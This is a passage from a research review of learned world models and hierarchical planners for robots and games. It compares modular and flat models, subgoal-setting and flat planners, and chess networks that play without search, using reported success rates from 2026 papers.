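LeWM's success rate fell from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, and DINO-WM's fell from 74% to 11%. Avoid-T ought to be the easier task, and it was for the network with true positions.

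The likely reason is the shortcut from the robot example. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so there are few examples of what other actions would do there. To check, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much LeWM's internal activity changed. In all four tasks, it changed less in regions where the recorded agents had nearly always behaved the same way. This is what one would expect if the model had partly learned where agents usually go instead of what each action does, but the evidence is only a correlation, and a small change doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

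The Sensorimotor World Model supports this explanation. Its extra exercise can be done only if the latent states reflect the action, and its success rate on Avoid-T was as high as on Push-T. It also did at least as well as before on the other three variants that involve no contact with an object. Yet its predictor has the same architecture as LeWM's, with no built-in division into parts. So a model can reuse what it has learned about movement without a modular architecture, although this one might have developed separate parts during training.

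Broader visual training helped less reliably. DINO-WM's encoder was trained on far more varied images than any of the tasks contain, but its planner did very badly on Avoid-T and very well on Cube-Hop. Images alone don't show what happens when an agent takes an unusual action. Unusual combinations of familiar positions can also cause errors in the other encoders, because the resulting image can be unlike any in the recordings.

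### When objects touch

All the models did worse when the new task required pushing, pulling or gripping an object in a new way, except a few that already scored low. The Sensorimotor World Model dropped from 85% on Push-T to 32% on Stack-T. Even the network with true positions dropped from 93% to 71% on the same two tasks, and from 74% on Insert-Peg to 17% on Extract-Peg. Its error in predicting the next step was tiny on Push-T but about 480 times higher on Stack-T.

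This matters for the claim about modularity because the network given true positions receives a state already divided into sensible variables. It still has to learn how the agent and the block affect each other, but not that they are separate objects. When there is no contact, the agent's new position depends only on its old position and its movement. During a push, the block's new position depends on the agent's position and movement and on the block's own position and orientation.

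Nam and colleagues describe one condition under which a model could handle new combinations even during contact. Suppose the world has ten variables with ten possible values each, and the next value of each variable depends on only three of them. The world has 10^10 possible states, far too many to record, but each variable's rule has only 10^3 = 1,000 cases. Recordings that cover all 10,000 cases across the ten rules therefore contain everything needed to predict what follows any of the 10^10 states. If different rules apply during free movement, contact and grasping, the recordings have to cover each situation.

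This is a good argument for separate parts, and it resembles Brafman and Domshlak's result that planning is easier when each variable interacts with few others. But it holds only if the model has learned each rule correctly, and training on recordings of skilled behaviour doesn't guarantee that. AnyGoal also didn't include a model built from separate rules, so its results don't show that modular models would succeed where ordinary ones fail.

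### Freezing the background and swapping the agent

Another approach is to build the separation into the model. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, divided the world model into an agent and a background, which communicate through an *interface* of a few numbers. At each step, the model first predicts the agent's new state from its old state and its action. It then calculates the interface from the agent's new state and the action, and finally predicts the new background from the old background and the interface:

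p(agent′ | agent, action) × p(interface | agent′, action) × p(background′ | background, interface)

The background part never receives the agent's state or action directly, so in principle it should work with any agent that produces suitable interface values. Training also limits how much information the interface can carry, which makes it less likely to include details such as the position of each leg. When Zhang and colleagues altered the interface values by hand, background pixels changed about four to five times as often as agent pixels, so the parts were largely but not completely separate.

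To test reuse, they trained the model on one of four tasks with simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. They then froze the core of the background part, moved it to another task, and trained a new agent part from scratch, along with a small adapter for the interface. The table shows the final scores out of 1,000. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two well-known world models without separate parts, were trained from scratch on each task.

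| Background learned in | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Hopper Hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | – | 746 | 722 | 321 |
| Walker Run | 940 | – | 566 | 97 |
| Cheetah Run | 780 | 318 | – | 249 |
| Hopper Hop | 653 | 309 | 598 | – |
| DreamerV3, from scratch | 958 | 636 | 821 | 281 |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 952 | 662 | 455 | 194 |

The clearest success was the transfer from Walker Walk to Walker Run, which keeps the same body and changes only the speed. Only one of the ten transfers between different bodies beat the better of the two ordinary models. That was Walker Walk to Hopper Hop, where scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. On Walker Run, a model given a background from another body scored less than half as high as one trained from scratch.

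The comparison also favours the modular model because it had already trained on another task. An ordinary model that had learned Walker Walk first might also have learned Walker Run faster. Without a test of such a model, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from separate parts and how much from extra experience.

The design limits what can be reused. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent affects the background but not the other way round. But the ground pushes back on a walker's feet, and the agent part has to relearn this for each new body. The frozen part mainly predicts how the scenery appears to move, which is probably not the hardest thing to learn about running. People also chose the number of parts and the direction of influence in advance.

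### Adding new parts without overwriting old ones

Modularity has a clearer benefit when an agent learns tasks one after another. Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before. Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, using six sequences of robot tasks that each ended with a task combining the earlier ones. In one sequence, the robot learned to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and then to open the drawer and put the cube inside.

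The modular model, a version of the Prismatic World Model (PWM), contains small networks called experts. It adds three for each new task, freezes the old ones, and learns how much weight to give each expert. Zhou and colleagues compared it with its closest ordinary counterpart, TD-MPC2. On a scale where a scripted expert policy scores 100, PWM's performance on earlier tasks fell by about 4 points on average, and TD-MPC2's fell by about 35.

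Some of this advantage follows from the design, since frozen experts can't change. The old experts also helped with the final task in some sequences. On a task that involved moving cubes between coloured bins, PWM did almost as well with only its old experts as with all of them, and it did badly with only the new ones.

But PWM didn't learn the combined tasks any faster than TD-MPC2. On the measure of how much prior training sped up learning, PWM scored 36 and TD-MPC2 scored 38. This may be because PWM chooses a single set of weights for a whole task. It can't use its drawer experts first and its cube experts afterwards, as a two-stage task seems to need.

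These results also depended on an encoder that Zhou and colleagues first trained on demonstrations of all the tasks, including the final ones, and then froze for both models. Without this pretrained encoder, PWM did no better than TD-MPC2, because the encoder kept changing and altering the inputs to the frozen experts, and a module is only reusable if its inputs keep the same meaning.

The broader encoder also seems to have helped the ordinary model reuse its knowledge. When TD-MPC2 had to learn its own encoder, its score for faster learning averaged about 17 on tasks that combined different movements and close to zero on tasks that combined different objects. The later score of 38 is much higher, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the averages cover four training methods. An ordinary model can also keep some old data. When Zhou and colleagues stored 5% of the recordings from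 each earlier task and mixed them into later training, forgetting fell by about half, and the models learned the final tasks faster than with any of the other standard methods.

In this benchmark, an ordinary model with a broadly trained encoder matched the modular one at learning new combinations. It was worse at retaining old tasks, but that is less of a problem for a developer who can store all the data and train on every task at once. None of these studies compared a modular model with an ordinary one trained on a much wider range of actions, which is the kind of data LeWM lacked in Push-T. PWM also gained capacity with every task, so part of its advantage may come from size.

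### World models written as rules

A world model can also be a set of rules written in code, each a separate part that people can read. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, built OneLife, a system that learns such rules from a single episode of a survival game. In the game, a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies, and many events are partly random.

Each rule, or *law*, has a precondition that determines when it applies and an effect on a few facts about the world. A law about zombies might apply only when a zombie is present, and predict only where it will move. If several laws predict the same fact, OneLife multiplies their probabilities together, after raising each to the power of a learned weight θ:

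p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × ...

φ₁(v) is the probability that the first law gives to the value v. Suppose one law gives a zombie a 60% chance of moving left and a 40% chance of moving right, with a weight of 2, and another gives 50% to each, with a weight of 1. The products are 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.18 for left and 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.08 for right. Dividing by their sum gives a 69% chance of moving left. A law with a weight of zero has no influence, so the system can propose many laws and let learning remove the bad ones. Each observation changes only the weights of the laws that applied to it. A prediction about a zombie doesn't involve the laws about crafting, so this is a form of lazy world modelling.

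Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, when all the others broke some rule of the game. OneLife was usually wrong, but it ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing. It also did better than PoE-World, an earlier system, in 16 of 23 scenarios.

PoE-World is also made of many small programs, so the 16 wins don't show that modular models beat monolithic ones. A better comparison is with WorldCoder, which writes one program for the whole world. WorldCoder never ranked the true state first, and its predicted states needed about three times as many corrections as OneLife's. However, WorldCoder's program is also deterministic, so it can't represent a zombie that moves at random. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of determinism from the effect of having a single program.

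OneLife also received a lot of help. The game supplied a complete list of objects and their properties, so the system never had to find the objects in an image. A language model explored the game and wrote the laws. Its instructions described the general features of survival games, such as hostile creatures and tools, but it had to discover the specific rules, although its training data may have covered similar games.

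*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to simulated robots working at a table. The system learns both symbols that describe the state of the world and *causal processes*, which describe how causes lead to effects over time. Some processes start with the robot's actions, while others continue by themselves, like water heating up or a row of dominoes falling. A language model proposes candidates, and a statistical method fits them to limited data.

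In five simulated environments, the learned models allowed fast planning on new tasks with more objects and more complicated goals than in training, and did better than a range of alternatives. A rule that applies to any domino can be used for twenty dominoes as easily as for five, whereas a network with a fixed list of inputs for five dominoes may be unable to represent a sixth. This is the best evidence here that separate parts help with new situations. But the language model's proposals, which draw on general knowledge about things like kettles and dominoes, also contribute to the result. An earlier version of *ExoPredicator* (2025) left larger and noisier environments for future work.

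### Does cleaner separation improve planning?

Better predictions don't always lead to better plans. In AnyGoal, the Sensorimotor World Model's prediction error was 84 times higher on Cube-Hop than on Cube, but its planner succeeded slightly more often. The planner only has to find one of the many ways to move a robot's hand through empty space. When the agent in TwoRoom had to follow a set route, LeWM's predictions over 25 steps became slightly more accurate, but its success rate fell from 89% to 81%. So modular models may not be more useful for planning, even if they generalise better.

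OneLife offers only a weak test of this. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) wrote two plans for each of three scenarios and simulated them with the learned laws. The simulations ranked the better plan higher every time. For example, they predicted that making a sword before fighting zombies would work better than fighting at once. Some plans took more than 30 steps, so the laws stayed accurate enough to rank plans over a fairly long simulation. But random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and the system compared ready-made plans instead of searching for its own.

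Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the question more directly in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*. Their main test was a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal while a ball moves around. In LeWM's latent state, the ball's movement can change the apparent distance to the goal even if the agent stands still. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a second network to split the latent state into separate codes for the fixed scene, the agent and the moving object.

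They did this by recording the same scene with every combination of four paths for the agent and four for the ball. If only the ball's path changed, training penalised any change in the agent's code, and vice versa. This required full control over the simulation as well as labels for the agent's and the ball's positions, neither of which a robot in a real kitchen would have.

The codes became much more separate. At first, changing the ball's path altered the agent's code about half as much as changing the agent's own path did. Afterwards, this fell to 13%. But the agent's code still contained information about the ball, since adding it to the other available information reduced the error in predicting the ball's state by 10% to 14%. In two driving simulators, the code for other traffic still changed more with the agent's own car than with the traffic it was supposed to represent.

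Separate codes were also not necessarily reusable. Shi and colleagues combined codes from recorded paths to reconstruct held-out situations. An early version of their method did this with 12% more error than a simpler way of producing the three codes, even though it reconstructed single observations better. They trained the final version without this goal and didn't test it on new combinations.

The benefit for planning was small and uncertain. Adding the three codes to the original latent state raised the success rate in the grid world from 78.8% to 82.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 7.8 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the ball's code with one from another episode, the success rate stayed at 82.4%, so the planner evidently wasn't using that code to locate the ball. In an earlier experiment, reducing the ball's influence made the planner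 more likely to choose the same first action when only the ball's situation changed, with agreement rising from 40% to 90%. But it reached the goal in only 6 of 50 episodes, down from 10.

A different change greatly improved planning. With the original latent state and the cross-entropy method, the agent reached the goal in 13.6% of episodes. Shi and colleagues then trained a network to read the agent's position, the goal and the walls from the same latent state, put them on a map, and ran an ordinary shortest-path search. This raised the success rate to 78.8%. The map is a small modular world model, since a planner can look up or change one wall without affecting the rest. It worked even though the underlying latent state was still entangled.

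The map planner also replanned after every step and used movement rules that the researchers supplied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity. The network that read the map learned from 98,000 images labelled with positions and walls, so the division into parts came from those labels, not from the world model's own training.

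## Do learned planners that set subgoals outperform those that do not?

Researchers normally pair LeWM and DINO-WM, two of the world models in the previous section, with a flat planner. In 2026 several groups added subgoals to these models, so there are now fairly direct comparisons of planners with and without subgoals.

The idea is older than these models. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, in which a high-level policy chooses goals in the latent space of a learned world model and a low-level policy learns to reach them. In 2024, Christian Gumbsch and colleagues introduced THICK, which learns a world model on two time scales. Both systems learn from rewards for particular tasks, whereas the newer models learn only to predict and are given a goal when planning starts.

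### Planning on two time scales

HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), combines an ordinary world model, which predicts one short step at a time, with a second predictor that makes longer jumps in the same latent space. To train the second predictor, the researchers picked a few moments from each recording. An encoder compresses all the actions between one moment and the next into a macro-action, which here is a short list of numbers. The second predictor learns to predict the later state from the earlier state and the macro-action.

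To plan, HWM repeats five steps:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image as latent states.
2. Search for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal.
3. Take the first state predicted along that sequence as the subgoal.
4. Search for primitive actions that lead to the subgoal, using the short-step predictor.
5. Carry out the first few actions, take a new image and start again.

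Because both predictors share a latent space, the low-level planner can aim for a predicted state just as a flat planner aims for a goal image. The researchers compared the two kinds of planner on a real robot arm, on Push-T and in simulated mazes. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

| Task | Flat | With subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: pick up and place a cup | 0 | 70 |
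| Robot arm: pick up and place a box | 0 | 60 |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17 | 61 |
| Maze, goal 5–8 squares away | 100 | 100 |
| Maze, 9–12 squares | 84 | 95 |
| Maze, 13–16 squares | 44 | 83 |

In Push-T and the mazes, subgoals made little or no difference on the shortest tasks and a large difference on the longest. HWM also matched or exceeded the flat planner's success rate with as little as a third of the computation. On Push-T, flat planners with larger models still performed worse than HWM.

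The flat planner failed on the robot arm's tasks, though they were not especially long, because it adjusts its actions to reduce the distance to the goal. To move a cup, the gripper must first fetch it, which can make the scene look less like the goal image. The planner therefore tends to settle on a shortcut, such as moving the empty gripper straight to its final position. With a subgoal in which the gripper is holding the cup, each part of the plan reduces the distance to its own target.

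Subgoals also reduce the number of predictions the planner has to chain together. Looking two seconds ahead took up to 16 predictions with the short-step model and one with the long-step model. The short-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but its errors accumulated, and beyond one and a half seconds the long-step model was more accurate.

The macro-actions were essential. On the robot, 16 short steps of seven numbers each come to 112 numbers, whereas a macro-action has only four. In the mazes, giving the high-level planner strings of primitive actions instead of compressed macro-actions cut its success rate from 95% to 52% at medium distances and from 83% to 37% at long ones. Both reduced rates were below the flat planner's, so adding a second time scale made planning worse unless the space of coarse actions was also made smaller.

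### What the higher levels leave out

HWM represents the world the same way at both levels, although a planner choosing a route rarely needs the details that matter for taking a step. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. Each higher level takes the states of the level below as input and predicts twice as far ahead per step.

In AntMaze, one of the tests, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Its legs swing back and forth many times while its location slowly changes. After training, a separate network could recover the robot's location accurately from every level, but it recovered the leg positions less accurately from higher levels, which had dropped details they couldn't predict far ahead. This happened in environments where some things changed much faster than others, but hardly at all in Push-T and Cube, where the robot and the objects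 change at more similar speeds.

The flat planner, which used LeWM, succeeded on 18% of AntMaze tasks. Planners with two, three and four levels succeeded on 39%, 73% and 63%, respectively. The three-level planner also used less computation than the flat one. A version of HWM with the same code, data and number of levels succeeded only a little more than half as often, so on this task having a separate description at each level mattered as much as setting subgoals.

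Zhang and colleagues tested what the more abstract description contributes by changing only how the flat planner measured distance to the goal. In the two-level model, measuring distance in the upper latent space gave 31% success without subgoals, compared with 39% for the full planner. In the three-level model, the same change gave at most 22%, compared with 73% for the full planner. A better measure of distance therefore explains much of the small improvement from adding a second level, but very little of the large improvement from adding a third.

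Subgoals also gave a steadier measure of progress in all four simulated environments. Zhang and colleagues scored how steadily the distance to the target fell in expert recordings, on a scale where 1 means that it fell at every step. The scores were between 0.89 and 1.00 when the target was the next subgoal, but between 0.48 and 0.75 when it was the final goal, so even an expert often seemed to be making no progress towards it.

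It remains unclear how much of the flat planner's trouble comes from lacking subgoals and how much from measuring distance poorly. Shi and colleagues' map planner, which used true path lengths and set no subgoals, did far better than a search in latent space. Such a map is much harder to make for tasks like having a robot pick up a cup.

Adding levels doesn't always help. On Push-T, a two-level planner did at least as well as the flat planner with the same amount of computation, but a three-level planner did badly, probably because it had too little training data. Each training example has to fit inside one recording, and Push-T recordings are short, so the three-level model was trained on only 58% of the transitions used to train LeWM.

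### Choosing where the hands go instead of how the joints bend

As the robot-arm example showed, subgoals in time shorten a plan but leave the number of actions at each step unchanged. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (Wang, Darrell and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of having many possible actions at each step.

Wang and colleagues worked with PEVA, a world model that predicts what a person would see after moving. Each action consists of 48 numbers that describe changes in the position of the pelvis and the angles of 15 joints. They let the planner choose *waypoints* instead, which are spots on the current camera image where the pelvis, the head or one of the hands should end up. Four waypoints with two coordinates each take eight numbers. A learned policy then turns the waypoints into eight steps of joint movements, covering two seconds, and PEVA predicts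 the result.

Without waypoints, a plan for those two seconds has 8 steps of 48 numbers each, or 384 numbers. If each number had only ten possible settings, there would be 10^48 possible actions at every step and 10^384 possible plans for the whole two seconds, compared with 10^8 possible sets of waypoints.

Reaching for a doorknob involves the shoulder, elbow and wrist together. The policy has learned from recordings of people which joint movements go together, so the planner never has to consider the enormous number of combinations that nobody would use. This saving doesn't require the joints to be independent, whereas planning each joint separately, as in the earlier example, does. A subgoal for the hand can therefore shrink a high-dimensional action space, as Daniel C's first assertion says, if the agent already has a skill for carrying it out.

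Wang and colleagues tested this on 128 tasks taken from recordings of people moving and handling objects. The planner received a goal image and had to bring the body into the pose from which it was taken. At the start, the joints were on average 70.4 cm from their goal positions. Searching over joint movements reduced this distance to 61.6 cm, and searching over waypoints reduced it to 37.4 cm, which is about 39% lower. The paper reports a 3.8-fold improvement because it compares the reductions in distance, 33 cm and 8.8 cm, rather than the distances that remained.

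A policy that acted directly from the goal image, without any search, did better than searching over joints, with an error of 58.5 cm. Search rounds after the first made the joint planner's results worse. The waypoint planner also reduced the average error in places that were not in the policy's training data, from 59.7 cm to 36.2 cm.

Adding a depth to each waypoint made the subgoals more precise but raised the number of coordinates from eight to twelve. The error rose to 42.0 cm, so with limited search, the less precise subgoals worked better.

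The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the smaller action space from that of the shorter horizon, because one set of waypoints replaces eight steps of 48 numbers each. The policy may also have helped by ruling out unnatural movements. But the planner chose only one set of waypoints per task, so it didn't benefit from a chain of subgoals.

### When the planner chooses bad subgoals

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that adding a second level of planning to LeWM usually made it perform worse, although HWM's results suggest that a second level should help. They kept the trained LeWM unchanged and added a macro-action encoder and a long-step predictor modelled on HWM's. On Push-T, the flat planner succeeded 94% of the time with goals 25 steps away, 53% at 50 steps and 18% at 75 steps. With subgoals, the success rates were 89%, 39% and 15%.

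To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the planner's subgoals with true ones, taken from later moments in the recording that ended at the goal. This raised the success rate at 50 steps to 73%. The low-level planner could evidently follow good subgoals, so the main problem was that the high-level planner chose bad ones.

They then compared the high-level planner's predictions for two jumps with the recordings. When they fed the recorded macro-actions into the long-step predictor, the error was 0.081 after the first jump and 0.216 after the second. With the macro-actions that the search chose, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. The chosen sequence was predicted to end almost exactly at the goal, much closer than the recorded one. But its first predicted state, which becomes the subgoal, was far from anything in the recording.

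This can happen because a macro-action is a list of numbers, and most such lists don't correspond to any real movement. The predictor wasn't trained on these lists, so its predictions for them can be very wrong. A search that tries thousands of lists will tend to pick those whose results the predictor overestimates.

Bacchus and Yang's planner could also make coarse plans that were impossible to refine, but it discovered this before acting. A learned model can predict that an impossible plan will work, and the agent then discovers the error only by trying the plan.

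To address this, Caselli and colleagues started the search from macro-actions that the encoder had produced from real recordings, and allowed only small changes to them. This raised the success rate from 39% to 49% at 50 steps and from 15% to 33% at 75 steps. They also tried choosing all the subgoals at the start and following them in order, instead of choosing again every few steps. Combined with the restricted search, this gave a success rate of 64% at 50 steps but only 22% at 75, probably because mistakes in a longer list of subgoals go uncorrected.

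The better subgoal method at each distance beat flat planning by 11 points at 50 steps and 15 points at 75. Caselli and colleagues chose these methods by trying several settings and reporting the best, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new tasks. They did the same for the flat planner, but with fewer settings. On Cube, where the flat planner still performed well at longer distances, the restricted search was 3 points better at the two shorter distances and 16 points better at the longest.

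### Better ways to find subgoals

Three other 2026 systems make it harder for the planner to choose an impossible subgoal. They differ in how much they search at the high level.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, which still searches, but mostly among states the agent can reach. Its high-level model is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Given the current state, it turns each list of random numbers into a state that the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. The planner searches over these lists for a chain of states that leads to the goal, and penalizes extreme values because they might produce unrealistic states. The high-level model doesn't predict actions, so a flat planner then finds the actions that lead from each state to the next.

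Given exact positions instead of images, ID-WM succeeded in an average of 96% of trials across six settings, compared with 41% for a flat planner. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a 135% gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the four Push-T settings. In a medium-sized maze, the flat planner succeeded in 97% of trials and ID-WM in 99%.

Zhou and colleagues also ran HWM and its flat counterpart, DINO-WM, on Push-T from images, and got very different results from those in the HWM paper.

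| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat DINO-WM, in HWM's paper | 84 | 55 | 17 |
| HWM, in its own paper | 89 | 78 | 61 |
| Flat DINO-WM, in ID-WM's paper | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| HWM, in ID-WM's paper | 96 | 46 | 14 |
| ID-WM, in its own paper | 90 | 60 | 50 |

In both papers, planning with subgoals outperforms flat planning at the longer distances. But HWM's success rate at 75 steps is 61% in one paper and 14% in the other. At 50 steps, the flat planner's score and HWM's fell by about the same amount from one paper to the other. Differences in the training data or search settings can apparently matter as much as the choice of planner, so ranking systems by comparing scores from different papers would be a mistake.

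In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) removed the high-level search. They added a small network to trained copies of HWM. The network takes the current state and the goal, and outputs what the long-step predictor needs to produce a subgoal. They trained it on recordings, with the last state of each stretch as the goal and the earlier states as the targets to reproduce. They tested it against other planners on the same four sets of 50 tasks. FourRoom is a navigation task with a distracting object that moves by itself.

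| Planner | Cube | Push-T | FourRoom | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (LeWM) | 26 | 47 | 40 | 18 |
| HWM, with high-level search | 51 | 49 | 72 | 35 |
| H-JEPA, two levels | 47 | 41 | 79 | 37 |
| HWM, with learned subgoals | 70 | 49 | 100 | 71 |
| HWM, with evenly spaced subgoals | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is the fairest comparison because one group ran all the planners on the same tasks. Subgoals helped a lot on three of the four benchmarks but hardly at all on Push-T, where H-JEPA did slightly worse than the flat planner. Learned subgoals were also faster to produce. The original HWM allows 9,000 to 72,000 updates to candidate plans each time it chooses a subgoal, while the new network needs only a handful of calculations. The whole system ran only 1.3 to 4.4 times as fast because the low-level search still took most of the time.

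The choice of subgoal matters a lot. In the last row of the table, the subgoals lie on a straight line in latent space between the current state and the goal, and the same low-level planner almost never succeeded. A point halfway between the latent states for two places may not correspond to any state the robot could be in, or it may correspond to one on the far side of a wall.

Xiang and Liu also trained a network to predict the next subgoal directly, bypassing HWM's long-step predictor. They tried this on only one copy of HWM, and the results were about the same on three benchmarks and worse on AntMaze (59% instead of 71%). Good subgoals can therefore come from something like habit, with no search and perhaps no high-level world model. Correa and colleagues' participants may have chosen their subgoals in a similar way, since they favoured places they had often passed through.

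*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) plans without a goal image. It trains a network on video demonstrations of each task, with no record of the actions, to predict what the scene should look like a short time later. A separate world model, trained on other recordings that include actions, finds actions that lead to each predicted scene.

In Basement, a simulated building where a four-legged robot must find one of 20 objects, FF-JEPA succeeded in 82% or 91% of trials, depending on the type of subgoal network. HWM succeeded in 29%, and a flat planner in 5%. On Push-T, FF-JEPA covered 82% of the target area with the block, compared with 41% for HWM and 15% for the flat planner. These gaps overstate the advantage of predicting subgoals, because FF-JEPA had demonstrations of the tasks, whereas the other two planners had only the goal image and a world model.

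The network with the lower of the two Basement scores always predicts the same subgoal in the same situation, so if the robot got stuck on a corner, the network kept predicting the subgoal that had got it stuck. The other network adds some randomness, so it eventually predicted a subgoal that freed the robot. On Push-T and a set of kitchen tasks, where this problem was rare, the randomness slightly reduced performance.

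### How far flat methods can go

Most of the flat planners in these comparisons are fairly basic. They predict one step at a time and adjust the actions based on the final predicted state. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) presents a better one, called GRASP.

GRASP first guesses every state between the start and the goal by placing the states along a straight line with some random variation. This initial path is not physically realistic and may, for example, run through a wall. GRASP then improves the whole path at once. It moves each state towards the one that the world model predicts from the state before it, and changes each action so that the prediction fits the next state better and lies closer to the goal. It also keeps adding noise to the states, which can help when the path gets stuck. Every so often, it runs the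 actions through the model in order and makes a small correction. Without this correction, the success rate on a 40-step task fell from 59% to under 2%.

Psenka and colleagues encountered a problem much like the one Caselli and colleagues found. A tiny change to a state could make the world model predict that the agent would reach a distant goal by doing nothing. GRASP avoids this by never adjusting a state to improve the prediction made from it.

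On Push-T with plans of 50 steps, GRASP succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 30% for the cross-entropy method. Its successful plans took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 96. At 40 steps the two were about equally successful, but GRASP was four times as fast. At 80 steps both methods usually failed, with GRASP succeeding 10% of the time and the cross-entropy method 3%.

A better search can therefore reduce how much flat planners' success rates drop on longer tasks, but the drop is still steep. Psenka and colleagues did not compare GRASP with a hierarchical planner. They also had it commit to a complete plan, while HWM and the others replan every few steps, so their success rates are not comparable. GRASP is also a borderline flat planner, because it works with intermediate states as a hierarchical planner does, but never fixes one before planning the rest.

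The strongest flat competitors are learned policies, which don't plan at all. In the FF-JEPA experiments, one such policy, Diffusion Policy, learned from the same demonstrations as the subgoal network, but with the actions included. It scored higher than FF-JEPA on Push-T (86% of the target area, against 82%) and on the kitchen tasks (95% success, against 89%), but lower in Basement (65%, against 82% or 91%). It also took between a fifth and a half as long per step. If someone has recorded the right actions for a task, imitating them can work better than planning with subgoals.

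Imitation is less dependable when the goal is new. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, ID-WM and a flat policy that imitated recorded behaviour both reached a fixed goal in Push-T every time. With randomly chosen goals, the flat policy succeeded in 21% of trials and ID-WM in 77%.

Policies can also use subgoals. HIQL, a well-known method from 2023, trains one policy to choose a subgoal and another to reach it. In the HWM experiments, HIQL did better than GCIQL, a closely related flat policy, at every distance. In the longest mazes, HIQL succeeded 48% of the time and GCIQL 33%. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests on Push-T with a fixed goal, the flat imitating policy beat HIQL 100% to 45%. When Zhou and colleagues added rotated copies of the recordings and used random goals, HIQL was ahead 32% to 15%.

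*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) examines how methods that learn from recorded data perform when given far more of it. On long tasks, such as steering a simulated humanoid through a giant maze, standard methods stop improving well before they master the task. Shortening the horizon lets them use the extra data. One way to shorten it is to use a policy that sets subgoals. Another, which involves no subgoals, is to judge each action by what happened several steps later instead of one step later.

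*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) attributes much of the success of policies like HIQL to nearby goals being easier to learn from. A single action barely changes the chance of reaching a goal hundreds of steps away, so random errors in estimates of that chance hide which action is better. The difference is easier to detect when the goal is ten steps away. HIQL trains its low-level policy only on nearby goals. When later given a distant goal, it picks a subgoal on the way and uses the low-level policy to reach that subgoal.

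A flat policy can learn the same behaviour during training. For each distant goal in the recordings, the trainer takes a state on the way as a subgoal, looks up what a policy for nearby goals would do to reach it, and teaches the flat policy to do that when given only the distant goal. Flat policies trained this way can match hierarchical ones, even though they use subgoals only during training.

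## Can a capable agent do without these properties?

A flat policy can learn in training what a hierarchical planner works out as it acts. The reader who commented on Daniel C's post in 2024 similarly thought that learning can do most of what people want search to do. An agent that had learned enough might need neither subgoals nor a modular world model, because it would never have to plan.

Daniel C agreed that learning can help a search, for example by suggesting which actions to try first, but gave three reasons to doubt that it could replace one:

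- Learning needs either examples of good actions or an environment like chess, where simulated play gives quick feedback.
- A search can use everything in the world model, so the agent needs less experience.
- A network that does a fixed amount of computation can solve fewer problems than a program that can keep working for as long as necessary.

The reader accepted these points and agreed that AI systems would still need search, if only to get learning started.

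### Grandmaster chess without search

Most strong chess programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play without searching. They took 10 million games from a chess website and had Stockfish, a leading program that uses search, spend 50 milliseconds judging each legal move in each position. This would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. To play, it scores every legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest score, without working through the opponent's possible replies.

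The network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people and solved 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have memorised the answers, because only about 1% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another network that plays at grandmaster level without search, this one from the program Leela Chess Zero.

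Search still makes chess programs much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, Leela was rated 2,418 without search and 2,858 with it. By the standard Elo formula, the version with search should score about 93% against the version without. Ruoss and colleagues' own network was rated 2,299, 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

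Chess is also the exception Daniel C allowed for, because Stockfish could supply as many examples of good moves as the network needed. Stockfish found those moves by searching, so the network depended on search done before the game. Leela likewise learned from games it played against itself using search. Learning therefore replaced search only during play, and perhaps not entirely, since researchers have found planning inside some small networks not designed to plan.

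Chess also tests only part of the claim about subgoals and modularity, because its action space is small, with about thirty moves in a typical position, and the board is small enough to represent completely.

### Scarce feedback, new facts and hard problems

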